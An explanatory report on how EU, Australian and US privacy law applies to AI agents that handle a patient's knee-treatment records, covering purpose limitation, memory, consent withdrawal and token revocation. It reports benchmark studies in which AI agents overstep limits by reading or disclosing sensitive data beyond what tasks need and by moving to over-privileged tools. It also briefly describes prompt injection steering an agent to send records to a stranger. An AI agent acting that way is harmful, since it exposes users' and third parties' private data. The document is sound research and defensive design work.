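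In 2013, EU regulators gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. The OAIC advises organisations to read an ambiguous primary purpose narrowly.

The provider cannot predict every task, but the user states a purpose each time she gives an instruction. The provider could therefore promise to use what the agent finds only for the current task, and to treat any other use as a new purpose. It would still be unclear whether "sort out my knee treatment" lets the agent check her bank balance. In the permission study, Yan classed reading a user's bank activity to help budget a trip as "data overreach", because the assigned task had not authorised it. By that reasoning, the agent arranging knee treatment should ask the user what she can spend instead of looking at her account.

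Some in the industry want looser limits. Some of the people the ICO consulted favoured letting users give an agent access to more data gradually, once it had proved reliable. Others wanted wide access from the outset, arguing that an agent with more context performs better and gives more personal results. That may well be true, but under the GDPR better performance justifies processing more data only if the task needs that data.

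### Five uses of the knee records

#### Reading old therapy notes

Suppose the clinic's portal also holds notes from sessions with a psychologist eight years ago. If the agent reads them while looking for the scan report, its purpose has not changed, but neither the specialist nor the insurer needs the notes. The provider in Madrid therefore breaches the minimisation rule and probably also lacks explicit consent. The provider in Sydney would struggle to show either necessity or consent. In Los Angeles, California's standard leads to the same result, though HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule does not apply because the clinic is releasing records to its own patient.

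The antidepressant prescription is harder to judge. A surgeon planning an operation will want to know what medication the patient takes, so an agent filling in a pre-operative form may need the patient's medication list. An agent that is only booking a first appointment does not need it yet.

For this reason, the AEPD recommends minimising data at every step, not just for the task as a whole. An agent needs the recipient's name to send an email but not to check its grammar, and it does not need to analyse the text when sending it. An agent checking whether an employee is on a guest list can ask the organiser instead of downloading the list. If a patient portal offers no option as narrow as "documents about the knee", the provider has to build that filter into its own search tool.

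#### Inferring a disability

The agent might combine the scan report with emails about missed work and difficulty on stairs, and infer that the woman has a disability, even though nobody told it so. The inference could help her, for instance if the agent requests a consulting room she can reach without stairs, or it could be wrong and keep affecting her later.

In the EU, an inference about someone's health is itself health data, so the provider needs a purpose and a valid exception for making it. Australia's OAIC treats information that an AI system infers about a person as newly collected, so a sensitive inference generally requires consent. In California, consumers can limit a business's use of their sensitive data if the business uses it to infer characteristics about them, but not otherwise.

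Requesting a room without stairs is part of arranging the treatment. The agent can do this without recording a disability anywhere, and adding "disabled" to her profile would not help with the task. The UK's ICO tells organisations to assess in advance whether an agent could infer sensitive data, and suggests technical restrictions as an alternative to finding a legal basis for such inferences.

#### Keeping the diagnosis in memory for later tasks

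The agent may need the diagnosis until the insurer pays. If it keeps the diagnosis longer in case it proves useful, the provider has a new, undefined purpose. In Madrid, this requires separate explicit consent, and the GDPR's limit on storage periods also applies. Australian law requires an organisation to take reasonable steps to destroy or de-identify information it no longer needs for any permitted purpose. California forbids a business from keeping data longer than reasonably necessary for the purpose it disclosed. An opt-in setting for storing health topics in memory, like Anthropic's, is a better basis than storing everything by default.

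Long-term memory is useful. For example, an agent that remembers a user's bad knee will not book her a skiing holiday. But the same memory is also available when the agent writes to her landlord.

The AEPD describes two extremes in organising an agent's memory. In one, all data goes into a single store and the agent decides what to use each time. In the other, the organisation divides memory by type of processing, then by case and by user, so that a login supplied for one purpose is not available for another. The AEPD accepts compromises between the two, and the separation can be physical, logical or based only on labels and search. It also recommends expiry dates and letting users switch memory off, which it distinguishes from telling the agent to ignore what it has stored.

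The guide is for organisations, but a consumer product could work the same way. The knee claim would have its own compartment, which the provider would delete when the claim closed. Only facts the user chose to keep, such as "avoid stairs", would move to general memory.

#### Passing the diagnosis to a travel agent's bot

Two months later, the woman asks her agent to book a week by the sea. While negotiating with a travel agency's booking bot, the agent mentions that she is recovering from a torn ligament. The agency may need to know that she wants a ground-floor room and help at the airport, but it does not need the diagnosis.

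In Madrid, the disclosure breaches both purpose limitation and data minimisation unless she explicitly agreed to it. In Sydney, a holiday is not directly related to knee treatment, so APP 6 requires consent. A train ticket to the specialist's clinic would be directly related, but a reasonable person would still expect the AI agent to share her travel needs but not the medical reason. In Los Angeles, if she did not direct the disclosure and the travel agent gives the provider something of value for the data, California law may treat the transfer as a sale that she can opt out of.

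#### Training a model on it

Training benefits the provider and its future customers but does nothing for the woman's treatment. Under the factors in Article 6(4) of the GDPR, the link between the two purposes is weak, the data is sensitive, and the consequences are hard to reverse because one person's data can't easily be removed from a trained model. The provider would need her explicit consent to use the diagnosis. Her consent could not cover her sister's messages, and several companies have promised the Irish regulator not to train on such messages.

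In its 2024 guidance, the OAIC warns developers that they will often struggle to show that people reasonably expected their data to be used for training. Using a diagnosis for training would also have to be directly related to the original purpose, and it is not.

United States law depends more on the provider's own wording, both under California's standard and in FTC enforcement. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition while suggesting that the feature was off unless they turned it on. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models it had built with customers' photos, along with all photos from closed accounts.

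### Limiting combinations of access

An attack can also make an agent serve someone else's purpose. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. It might then send the scan report to a stranger.

The AEPD suggests a "Rule of 2" as a minimum safeguard. The idea comes from browser security in 2021, and several authors, including Meta, later adapted it to AI agents. An agent should have at most two of these three abilities unless a human supervises it:

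1. It processes content from outside that nobody has checked.
2. It can reach sensitive data.
3. It can act automatically, for instance by sending messages or changing records.

The knee agent has all three, since anyone can send the woman an email, her records are sensitive, and the agent books and files claims. It needs both the records and the mailbox to do the job, so the realistic option is for her to approve its actions. But the AEPD's third category is wide. It includes writing to long-term memory, and a web search can also send data out. Asking her only before payments and bookings would not satisfy a strict reading of the rule, and asking before every search would produce the stream of prompts that people approve without reading.

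The AEPD describes the rule as a starting point that focuses on cybersecurity. The rule does not replace data minimisation, because an agent that waits for approval before every action could still read all the therapy notes.

### Contextual integrity

Most researchers who test how agents use personal data rely on contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. *Say Something Else* (2026) explains that the theory treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information in a particular social setting, rather than as secrecy or control. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five features that define a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the data is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence or in return for payment.

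Changing one feature of an acceptable flow of information can make it unacceptable. When the woman's doctor sends her diagnosis to a surgeon in confidence, everyone involved follows the norms of medicine. If the doctor sends it to her employer instead, only the recipient has changed, but the flow now breaks those norms.

The theory partly resembles the legal tests. Article 6(4) refers to the context of collection, and both APP 6 and California's regulations refer to reasonable expectations. But the theory gives less weight to what a company writes in its privacy notice. A statement that the provider may share data "to improve your experience" does not change what patients and doctors expect of each other. The theory also applies naturally to the sister's messages, where the user's consent does not help.

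Its main weakness is that somebody has to specify the norms. *Say Something Else* points out that people often disagree about what violates privacy. Norms for AI agents are especially unsettled. An agent that opens a user's medical file discloses nothing if it is like her own notebook, but it has already disclosed the file if the company behind it counts as a recipient. Most experiments count only what the agent passes on to others, which amounts to treating the agent like a notebook.

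### Do agents keep to the data a task needs?

#### What agents disclose

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, a shopping site and a site for software projects. Each task came with an invented chat, email thread or note that contained the necessary information and some irrelevant sensitive details, such as a divorce. The agents typed irrelevant details into the site in about 10% of tasks when they ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 46% when they ran on GPT-4o mini. Most of the leaks happened when agents wrote long texts such as forum posts.

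The researchers also asked the models directly whether sharing the details would be acceptable. GPT-4o mini approved in only 11% of cases, far below its leakage rate, while the two Llama models leaked somewhat less than their answers suggested. A model's answers about privacy therefore do not reliably predict what it will do.

*PrivacyFlow* criticises AgentDAM for counting any use of the sensitive details as a leak, whoever receives them. The models AgentDAM tested are also old by now. A newer test, *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026), takes the recipient into account. It gave 15 agents 117 scenarios with personal calendars, messages and lists, most of them involving a vague request such as "summarise my list". On average, the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98%, yet both usually included the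 information the task required, so task performance is a poor guide to whether an agent will withhold what it should.

The most recent study, *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested 12 agents, including some built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 936 tasks across 11 applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. In one example, an agent writing an update about a job candidate shared a background check with the hiring manager. Every agent completed more than 93% of the tasks, but the agents leaked protected data in 32.5% to 94.4% of them. Leak rates depended on both the model and the software running it. Claude Opus 5 leaked data in 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code and 43.6% in OpenClaw.

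The agents were more careful with data that looks sensitive. On average they leaked 17% of credit card details and 29% of social security numbers, compared with 77% of booking details and 85% of personal preferences. They also broke rules on health data less often than they broke the GDPR's general rules. This suggests they would be somewhat more careful with the scan report than with the monthly payments to a psychologist, which reveal something about health without looking like a medical record.

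Neither of the 2026 tests measures how often agents leak in everyday use. Both research teams searched for scenarios in which another agent had already failed, and Guo and colleagues worded tasks to encourage leaks, for example by asking for a "self-contained" briefing. Goel and Gurevych say their figures are better for ranking agents than for estimating real-world rates.

#### What agents read

An agent that opens the therapy notes but doesn't disclose them would pass all three of those tests. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead tested what data agents access. In each of its 1,182 cases, the agent could finish the task with a narrow set of data but could also take more, for example by requesting every field in a patient's record when it needed only two laboratory results. Some cases tested whether an agent would retrieve evidence for a sensitive inference, such as itemised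 purchases that suggest a pregnancy.

All ten models took unnecessary sensitive data in some cases, from 7% for a small Llama model to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. More capable models tended to take more, perhaps because weaker ones often failed before reaching the data. But GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and took such data in only 21% of cases, so a model can be capable without taking as much. The study used synthetic records and did not include the newest models as of late 2026. It also does not show how often real tasks offer such a clear choice between narrow and broad data.

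#### What agents recall

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested the memory problem directly in *CIMemories*. They invented ten people with about 147 personal facts each, put all of a person's facts into the model's input, and asked it to write messages to recipients such as a landlord, a bank or a doctor. For each message, some facts were necessary to share and others were inappropriate.

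The study had each model write every message five times and measured the share of a person's facts that the model revealed at least once where it should have withheld them. This share ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B, but GPT-4o also conveyed only 44% of the necessary facts. The inappropriate disclosures included telling a landlord about a suspended nursing licence and a financial aid office about blood pressure medication.

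The share of facts that GPT-5 revealed inappropriately rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when it attempted each task five times. A provider that tests an agent only once on each task would miss many of these disclosures.

The test gave the models no tools and asked for a single message each time, so it does not show how a full agent would behave. It also effectively tested only the single shared store that the AEPD contrasts with divided memory. Still, as the researchers added more irrelevant facts to GPT-5's memory, violations rose and the messages became no more complete, which supports separating memory.

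The labels in CIMemories and AgentCIScope also need some caution, because they come from a language model rather than from people and leave out disputed cases. Both papers had a model judge what was inappropriate while playing people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy, and kept only the items on which all three personas agreed.

#### Whether instructions help

Prompting an agent to be careful with personal data limits what it writes more than what it reads. In AgentDAM, a prompt that explained which data was sensitive and gave worked examples cut GPT-4o's leakage from 36% to 9%, while its task completion fell from 46% to 42%. Goel and Gurevych reduced leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points with three simple measures, and the agents also became more useful. In CIMemories, cautious prompts mostly made GPT-5 share less of everything. In PrivacyPeek, such prompts prevented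 only a small part of the excessive reading.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) examined the related idea of labeling each tool with the amount of access it carries. The labels often only delayed an agent's move to a more powerful tool, especially after another tool had failed. An instruction to use the least powerful tool helped, but the paper still recommends enforcement outside the agent. For the knee task, a search tool that cannot return therapy notes is safer than an instruction not to read them.

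### Are agents and data protection law mismatched?

In a National Law Review article, Minssen, Fenwick and their co-authors doubt that anyone can declare an agent's data use in advance, and they extend this argument to data protection law as a whole. They argue that purpose limitation loses its meaning because an agent keeps reapplying what it has learned, and that an agent reasons too quickly to pause for a compatibility assessment under Article 6(4) whenever its purpose shifts. They consider rigid minimisation unworkable if society wants the benefits of the technology. In their view, even the scope of the law becomes unclear, because an agent can combine apparently anonymous signals into facts about a person.

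Hahn and Alva reject the idea that AI needs its own privacy principles. They agree that stating a purpose in a privacy notice is not enough, since "assist the user" can permit nearly anything. They propose building the purpose into the system. The provider would decide which tools and data sets an agent can use for a task, which memories it can consult, whether data can move between contexts, when the user must confirm, and whether anyone can use the results for training.

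In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, Webber describes how companies can apply purpose limitation in practice. A procurement agent may need a supplier's risk score but not its entire litigation files, and an outside service may need only the yes-or-no result of an identity check. Webber recommends deciding before deployment what data each one needs, and deleting data or removing access as soon as the purpose is fulfilled.

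Hahn and Alva have the better argument on purpose limitation. As with consent, the provider has to settle the purpose beforehand but does not have to settle every step. The agent does not have to assess whether a use is compatible with that purpose in the middle of a task. The provider can decide in advance that diagnoses do not go to travel companies, and the software that carries out tool calls can block a call that would send them or hold it until the user answers.

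The mismatch argument is stronger on minimisation and inference. An agent often cannot tell whether an email is relevant without reading it, and a model that has read a set of bank payments may draw conclusions from them that no access rule can prevent. The experiments are also evidence against any design that leaves these decisions to the model. These limits are serious, but they support narrower access and separate memory more clearly than they support new legal principles. Minssen and co-authors themselves recommend controls that operate while the agent is running and, where feasible, processing data on the user's device. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether legislators also need to act.

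Purpose limitation is hardest to apply to always-on agents. When such an agent notices a price drop on a television, it is not acting on a user instruction that the provider could use to limit the data. The provider could instead ask the user to choose standing purposes, such as monitoring purchases for refunds, and keep separate data and memory for each. Looking through everything for ways to help is not a specific enough purpose under the GDPR, however well the agent is engineered.

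## Withdrawing consent under the three legal systems

Suppose the woman with the injured knee changes her mind a week after giving her instruction. The agent has already booked the specialist and filed the insurance claim, and the provider has her scan report in its memory and logs. She may want any of five things:

- **An end to access.** The agent opens no more of her email, portal or bank records.
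- **An end to use.** The provider stops using what it has already collected.
- **Deletion.** The provider destroys its copies.
- **Notice to recipients.** Everyone who received her data learns that she has changed her mind.
- **Reversal.** Someone cancels the booking and the claim.

Withdrawing consent does not achieve all five in any of the three legal systems, though people tend to assume it does. Withdrawal is the legal act of taking back consent, while revocation is the technical act of cancelling an agent's access. (Some US laws also call the legal act revocation.) One can happen without the other. If she disconnects the agent on her email service's settings page, she ends its access to her mail but does not address the scan report in its memory. If she instead writes to the provider to withdraw her consent, the agent's access token may keep working until somebody cancels it.

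### Ending access

Article 7(3) of the GDPR requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it, and requires the controller to tell people about the right to withdraw before they consent. The EDPB's guidelines on consent give the example of a festival that collects consent on a ticket website but accepts withdrawals only by phone, on working days between 8am and 5pm. The call is free, but the festival still breaks the rule because ticket buyers could consent with one click at any hour. An agent provider that obtains consent through a "connect" button therefore needs a "disconnect" button that is about as easy to find. Sending the user to the settings pages of five record holders would probably not be enough.

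Australia's Privacy Act has no such provision, so the rules on withdrawal come mostly from the OAIC's guidelines. Under these, people may withdraw consent at any time through an easy and accessible process, and organisations should explain the consequences, such as losing a service. The guidelines are not binding, but a provider that ignored a withdrawal and kept collecting health information would be doing so without consent, which the Act generally forbids.

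The Consumer Data Right is much stricter. An individual's consent lasts at most twelve months, so access ends even if she forgets about it. The accredited business must give her an online dashboard that shows what she has agreed to share and when the consent expires, and lets her withdraw. Her bank must provide a dashboard too, and she can withdraw through either one because the business and the bank must notify each other. If she withdraws in writing instead, the accredited business must act within two business days.

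In the United States, a patient can revoke a HIPAA authorisation in writing at any time, and the revocation takes effect when the clinic receives it. The woman in Los Angeles never signed an authorisation, so she has none to revoke. She let the agent into the portal herself, so she has to end its session, change her password or disconnect the app. California's privacy statute does not help much either, because there is no consent to withdraw in cases where the statute does not require it.

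Some other states come closer to the European rule. Connecticut requires consent to process sensitive data, and companies must make revoking that consent at least as easy as giving it. After a revocation, the company has at most fifteen days to stop processing the data. The federal open-banking rule, which the CFPB currently cannot enforce, would have let bank customers revoke a company's access as easily as they had granted it, without cost or penalty and without waiting for its yearly expiry.

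An AI agent can read thousands of messages in two business days, let alone fifteen calendar days. A user who wants to end its access immediately has to revoke that access technically as well as withdraw consent.

### Ending the use of data already collected

#### European Union

Withdrawal under the GDPR is not retroactive. If the provider lawfully read the scan report on Monday and the woman withdraws consent on Friday, Monday's reading remains lawful, and she cannot claim compensation for it. But the GDPR's definition of processing includes storage, so from Friday the provider needs another legal ground even to keep the report.

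Withdrawal removes only consent. Where processing rests on a different ground, she needs a different remedy:

- The provider can probably search her ordinary email because her contract with it requires this. To stop the search, she has to cancel the task or the subscription.
- The provider might rely on legitimate interest to process her sister's ordinary messages. The sister never consented, so she has nothing to withdraw, but she can object under Article 21. The provider must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons that outweigh her interests, or needs the data for legal claims.
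- The clinic keeps its own records because Spanish law requires it to do so for at least five years after each course of treatment ends. Neither withdrawal nor objection changes that.

The EDPB's guidelines do not allow a provider that asked for consent to switch silently to another legal ground when someone withdraws it. Under the guidelines, it is unfair to tell people they have control over the processing when the controller intends to continue regardless.

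The woman's position is strongest for her diagnosis and scan report, because the provider has few alternatives to explicit consent for health data. Her position on ordinary data may weaken if the revised GDPR lets AI companies rely more on legitimate interest, because users would then more often have to object instead of withdrawing consent. When a user objects, the company can argue that its reasons outweigh the user's.

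#### Australia

Under the OAIC's guidelines, an organisation cannot rely on withdrawn consent for any future use or disclosure. However, the Privacy Act requires consent mainly when an organisation collects health information. The organisation can then use the information for the primary purpose of collection without asking again. A provider could therefore accept the withdrawal, stop collecting, and argue that it never needed her consent to keep using the scan report.

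The strength of that argument depends on how the provider defined its purpose. If it collected the report to arrange her knee treatment and she has called that off, the purpose has ended. If it collected the report to "run your personal agent" and she keeps her subscription, it can argue that the purpose continues. The OAIC advises reading an ambiguous primary purpose narrowly, which favours the user, but a court could disagree.

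#### United States

HIPAA's right to revoke an authorisation has a reliance exception, which protects anything the clinic has already done relying on the authorisation. If a patient authorised the clinic to send her records to her employer, and the clinic sent them the day before her revocation arrived, the clinic did nothing wrong and does not have to retrieve them. The health department also applies the exception to research. A hospital may keep using data it has already collected from a participant as far as necessary to protect the integrity of the study, for instance to account for the participant's withdrawal.

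In California, the woman can opt out of the sale of her data and limit some uses of her sensitive data, but this does not give her a general right to stop the provider from using data for the service she signed up for. The open-banking rule would have gone further for bank data. After a revocation, a company could have kept or used data it had already collected only if this was still reasonably necessary for a service the customer had requested.

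### Having copies deleted

Article 17 of the GDPR requires a controller to erase data without undue delay when someone withdraws the consent on which the processing rests and no other legal ground exists. The same duty applies if the controller no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or must uphold an objection to the processing. The duty has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. The provider in Madrid could rely on the legal claims exception to keep a short record of the woman's consent, but it would be hard to justify keeping her whole scan report for that purpose.

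Australia has no general right to erasure, but APP 11.2 requires organisations to destroy or de-identify information they no longer need. The provider decides when it no longer needs the scan report, and it can then de-identify the report instead of destroying it. The woman can ask for deletion and complain to the OAIC, but she cannot force the provider to delete the report. If the clinic is private, New South Wales law requires it to keep her records for at least seven years after it last treated her.

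The Consumer Data Right also gives a customer more control over deletion. She can require an accredited business to delete her data, rather than de-identify it, once the business no longer needs it. The business must also delete copies, keep a record of the deletion, and make sure companies holding the data for it do the same.

California gives consumers a right to deletion that does not depend on withdrawing consent. A business normally has 45 days to comply and can extend this once. It may keep data it needs to finish a transaction the consumer requested, maintain security, meet legal duties, or support internal uses she would reasonably expect. The right covers data the business collected "from the consumer". A provider could argue that it collected the scan report from the clinic, even though it used her login and followed her instructions. She has the stronger argument, but the point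 is unsettled.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in 2024, is a stronger law for health data not covered by HIPAA. A consumer can withdraw consent and have her health data deleted, including from archives and backups, though the company has up to six months to clear the backups. HIPAA lets patients ask for corrections to their records but gives them no right to have the records deleted.

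### Telling the companies that received the data

#### Proximus

In *Proximus NV v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered what a company must do when it shares a person's data with others and the person then withdraws consent. Proximus, a Belgian telecoms company, published telephone directories listing its own subscribers and those of other operators. A customer of one of those operators, Telenet, asked Proximus to remove his contact details.

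Proximus changed a code in its database so that the subscriber's details would no longer appear. Telenet's next list of subscribers did not reflect his request. It overwrote the change, and his details were public again. Proximus had also passed them to other directory publishers. Belgium's data protection authority fined Proximus €20,000, and a Brussels court asked the CJEU to interpret the GDPR.

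Subscribers usually consented only once, to their own telephone company. Telenet, Proximus and the other publishers each relied on that one consent for the same purpose. From this the CJEU reasoned as follows:

1. After the withdrawal, no company that relied on the consent had a legal ground to publish the details.
2. If the customer had to contact every company separately, withdrawing would be much harder than consenting, contrary to Article 7(3).
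3. He therefore needed to contact only one of the companies, and it could be any of them.
4. That company had to tell the one that had supplied the data and those to which it had passed the data on. They in turn had to tell the companies they had supplied.

The court based the duty to pass on the withdrawal partly on the GDPR's general accountability rules and partly on Article 19. Under that article, a controller that erases data must tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It must also tell the person who the recipients are, if asked. Because Proximus had made the details public, it also had to take reasonable steps to inform search engines.

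#### What Proximus means for agents

AI agents could easily repeat the mistake in the Proximus case. If the provider deletes the diagnosis from the agent's memory but leaves her mailbox connected, the agent may find the referral the next time it goes through her email and save the diagnosis again.

The duty to pass on a withdrawal works best where several companies rely on one consent. For instance, an agent provider and a company that gathers medical records might use a single consent screen that names both. The woman in Madrid could then withdraw her consent through either company, which would have to tell the other. A model supplier that acts only as a processor has to follow the agent provider's instructions anyway.

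The specialist and the insurer, by contrast, each have their own legal ground for keeping the data. Article 19 still requires the provider to tell them that it has erased its data, but they do not have to erase theirs. Her diagnosis could therefore remain in their files even after they receive the notice.

Notifying recipients is also harder in practice when an agent has shared the data. The directory publishers knew who had received each list, but an agent chooses recipients as it works. It may have sent the words "torn ligament" to four surgeon directories while looking for a specialist, and a provider that did not record those searches cannot notify them. The provider might call notification "impossible" under Article 19, but a regulator could answer convincingly, under the GDPR's accountability rules, that the provider built a system that loses track of recipients. In a 2023 case against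 the Austrian postal service, the CJEU also held that people who request access to their data can generally learn the recipients' names, not just categories such as "health services". The UK regulator, the ICO, has warned that agents' complex data flows make it harder to remove information after someone withdraws consent.

#### Australia and the United States

Australian law does not generally require an organisation to tell recipients that someone has withdrawn consent. However, if an organisation corrects someone's information and she asks it to notify another organisation that received the old version, it must take reasonable steps to do so. The woman in Sydney could therefore have the provider tell the insurer that the information it received named the wrong knee, but she could not require the provider to tell the insurer that she had withdrawn her consent.

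In California, a business that receives a deletion request must tell its service providers to delete the data. It must also notify any companies to which it sold the data, or with which it shared it for targeted advertising, unless this is impossible or disproportionate. The specialist and insurer are in neither group because they received her data at her own direction. Washington's law avoids this gap by requiring a company to pass a deletion request to every third party with which it shared the health data. The third party must comply, which is a stronger requirement than the notice required by Article 19 of the GDPR.

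Regulators sometimes impose similar duties after a violation. The FTC's order against GoodRx required the company to tell third parties to delete the users' health data they had received.

### Where Australian reform stands

Australia's government has proposed a right to erasure in its second round of privacy reform. A review of the Privacy Act made 116 proposals in 2023, and the government agreed to 106 of them, many only in principle. The first round, in 2024, dealt with 23, according to Johnson Winter Slattery's *Second tranche of Australian Privacy Act reform*. The second round is a draft bill, the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026). The department closed its consultation on 18 September, and none of the draft was law in early December 2026.

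The draft would add conditions for consent to the Act, including that consent must be "current". The Attorney-General's Department explains in its consultation paper that consent is current only if the person has not withdrawn it. This would give withdrawal a firmer basis than the OAIC's guidelines do. But the definition omits the 2023 review's recommendation that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it.

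The draft would also not fully close the gap between collection and use. It would still require consent mainly for collecting sensitive information and for trading personal information. Any later use would have to be "fair and reasonable", which depends partly on what a reasonable person would expect and whether the individual had a genuine choice. A provider that kept using a diagnosis after the user withdrew consent would have trouble passing that test, but it could still argue that it did.

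The new right to erasure would apply only to large digital platforms. A platform would qualify if its corporate group had worldwide revenue of at least A$500 million, or if it averaged at least 2.5 million monthly users in Australia. Information Age's *Australians to gain right to erasure under privacy reforms* includes large AI platforms among those covered. The draft does not name AI services, but it refers to categories in the Online Safety Act. One of these, "designated internet services", is very broad, and Australia's online safety regulator already applies it to some generative AI. The largest agent providers would therefore probably be covered, but a start-up with a popular email agent might not be.

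A covered platform would have to destroy a person's information on request and tell her in writing what it had done. It could refuse if:

- the law requires it to keep the information
- the information is strictly necessary for a service she has asked it to continue providing
- destruction remains technically impossible or infeasible after it has taken reasonable steps
- one of several public-interest or health exceptions applies, or the request is frivolous.

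The technical exception could matter a lot for agents, because their providers may find it hard to locate every copy. The department's paper discusses the same wording in a proposed exception to the right of access. It says an organisation that deliberately designs a system to make access impossible is unlikely to have taken reasonable steps. The same reasoning should apply to deletion. The draft would also require every organisation covered by the Act to be able to identify the personal information it holds, so that it can protect that information and destroy it when necessary.

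The proposed right has two limits. A platform would not have to tell recipients about a deletion, so there would be no chain of notifications like the one in *Proximus*. It also would not have to act on requests about information it holds only as a processor, a category the draft would introduce into Australian law. If the agent provider rents its model from a company that acts only as a processor, the woman in Sydney could not directly require that company to delete her data.

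### Undoing what the agent did

Privacy law barely addresses reversing an agent's actions. The woman had authorised the agent when it booked the specialist, so the booking stands unless the specialist's terms or consumer law let her cancel. EU consumers can cancel many online purchases within fourteen days, but that right excludes health care. She can withdraw the insurance claim, but the insurer has still read her diagnosis. The AEPD lists reversibility of agents' actions among the measures that organisations can adopt. Reversibility can help with a draft email or a calendar entry, but not with a disclosure.

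#### Actions after the authority has ended

An agent may also complete a transaction after the user has ended its authority. Suppose a user cancels her agent's access on Tuesday, but it has already queued a message agreeing to a non-refundable deposit for an operation, which reaches the specialist on Wednesday. The user may have to pay, because the specialist dealt with the agent the week before with her approval and doesn't know she has since cancelled its access.

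The rule comes from agency law, which governs people (principals) who act through others (agents). An agent has actual authority when the principal has given it permission, and apparent authority when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that it has permission. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, says that ending actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe the agent has permission. Otherwise, everyone who dealt with an agent would have to check with the principal each time.

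A person can remain bound by an agent's acts after the agent's authority ends if the outsider dealing with the agent does not know it has ended. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), an English case used here only for comparison, a man had let his wife buy goods on credit from a tradesman. He then became mentally ill, which ended her authority, but she went on buying. After he recovered, he had to pay because the tradesman had not known of the illness. Australian courts apply the same general principle. The EU has no common agency law, but Spain's Civil Code has similar protections. If someone appoints an agent to deal with particular people, revoking the appointment does not affect those people until they know about it. A contract made after the authority ended is also valid if neither the agent nor an outsider acting in good faith knew that it had ended.

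These rules assume that the agent is a person. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so an AI agent cannot be an agent in the legal sense. A court could treat the provider as the woman's agent, or the software as her own means of communication. Under either approach, the specialist's case would depend on what the woman had led the specialist to believe. If the provider kept acting for her after learning that she had revoked its authority, she might be able to recover the deposit from the provider, depending on its terms.

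The safest course is to tell the people the agent has been dealing with, starting with the bank. If a customer gives someone the means of access to her account, US rules on electronic payments treat that person's payments as authorised until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. Cancelling the subscription with the agent provider does not notify the bank. EU payment law and Australia's ePayments Code generally protect customers from losses that occur after they report that someone is misusing their login.

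Outsiders have no easy way to check an agent's authority. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone validly granted that authority. They propose registering agents and linking each one to a legally responsible person, with machine-readable legal terms that software would check whenever the agent acts. If clinics and shops consulted such a register, an entry ending an agent's authority could serve as notice to all of them, but it would do little to notify those that did not consult it.

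Apparent authority can bind the woman to a contract, but it cannot count as her consent under the GDPR, because that consent has to express her own wishes. She could therefore owe the specialist a deposit for an operation she never wanted, even though the agent provider had no legal ground to send the specialist her scan report.

### The five wants in the knee-treatment example

The table assumes that the woman subscribed to the agent herself and withdraws after it has booked the specialist and filed the claim.

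| What she wants | Sydney | Madrid | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the agent's access | The provider loses its basis for collecting more health information; automatic expiry only for bank data under the Consumer Data Right | The provider must stop where it relies on consent; for the rest, she ends the task or the contract | She disconnects the agent or changes her passwords; she has no HIPAA authorisation to revoke |
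| End the use of data already collected | Depends on how the provider defined its purpose | Yes for health data; for ordinary data, when she ends the contract or objects successfully | She can opt out of sale and limit some uses of sensitive data |
| Have copies deleted | The provider must destroy or de-identify what it no longer needs, but she cannot insist; the clinic keeps its records | Yes from the provider, with exceptions; the clinic and insurer keep what the law requires or their own legal grounds allow | Yes from the provider, if California's statute covers it, with exceptions; the clinic and insurer keep their records |
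| Have recipients told | No general duty | The provider must tell the specialist, the insurer and any other recipients unless this is impossible or disproportionate | The provider must tell its service providers and any buyers of the data, but not the specialist or insurer |
| Undo the booking and the claim | Only under the specialist's and insurer's terms or general contract and consumer law | The same; the EU's fourteen-day right to cancel excludes health care | The same |

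## What happens inside an agent system when access is revoked

If an agent uses an access token, the user can usually revoke its access with one click. The revocation takes effect in stages, and the agent can keep some access after the click.

### From the click to the last read

Suppose the woman with the injured knee wants her agent out of her mailbox. The usual procedure comes from a standard known as RFC 7009, which Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) set out in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*:

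1. She clicks "disconnect" beside her email account in the agent's app.
2. The agent provider sends its refresh token to the email service's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, and asks the server to cancel it.
3. The authorisation server checks that the token belongs to this provider and cancels it. The provider can no longer get new access tokens.
4. The authorisation server should also cancel any access tokens it has already issued under the same permission, but the standard only recommends this.
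5. The authorisation server confirms the request, and the provider must stop using the token.

The server's confirmation is fairly weak evidence that the request revoked a working token, because the server sends the same success code if the token was already invalid. If the server is temporarily unavailable, the provider has to assume that the token still works and try again later. A provider that displayed "disconnected" without retrying would leave the agent's access intact.

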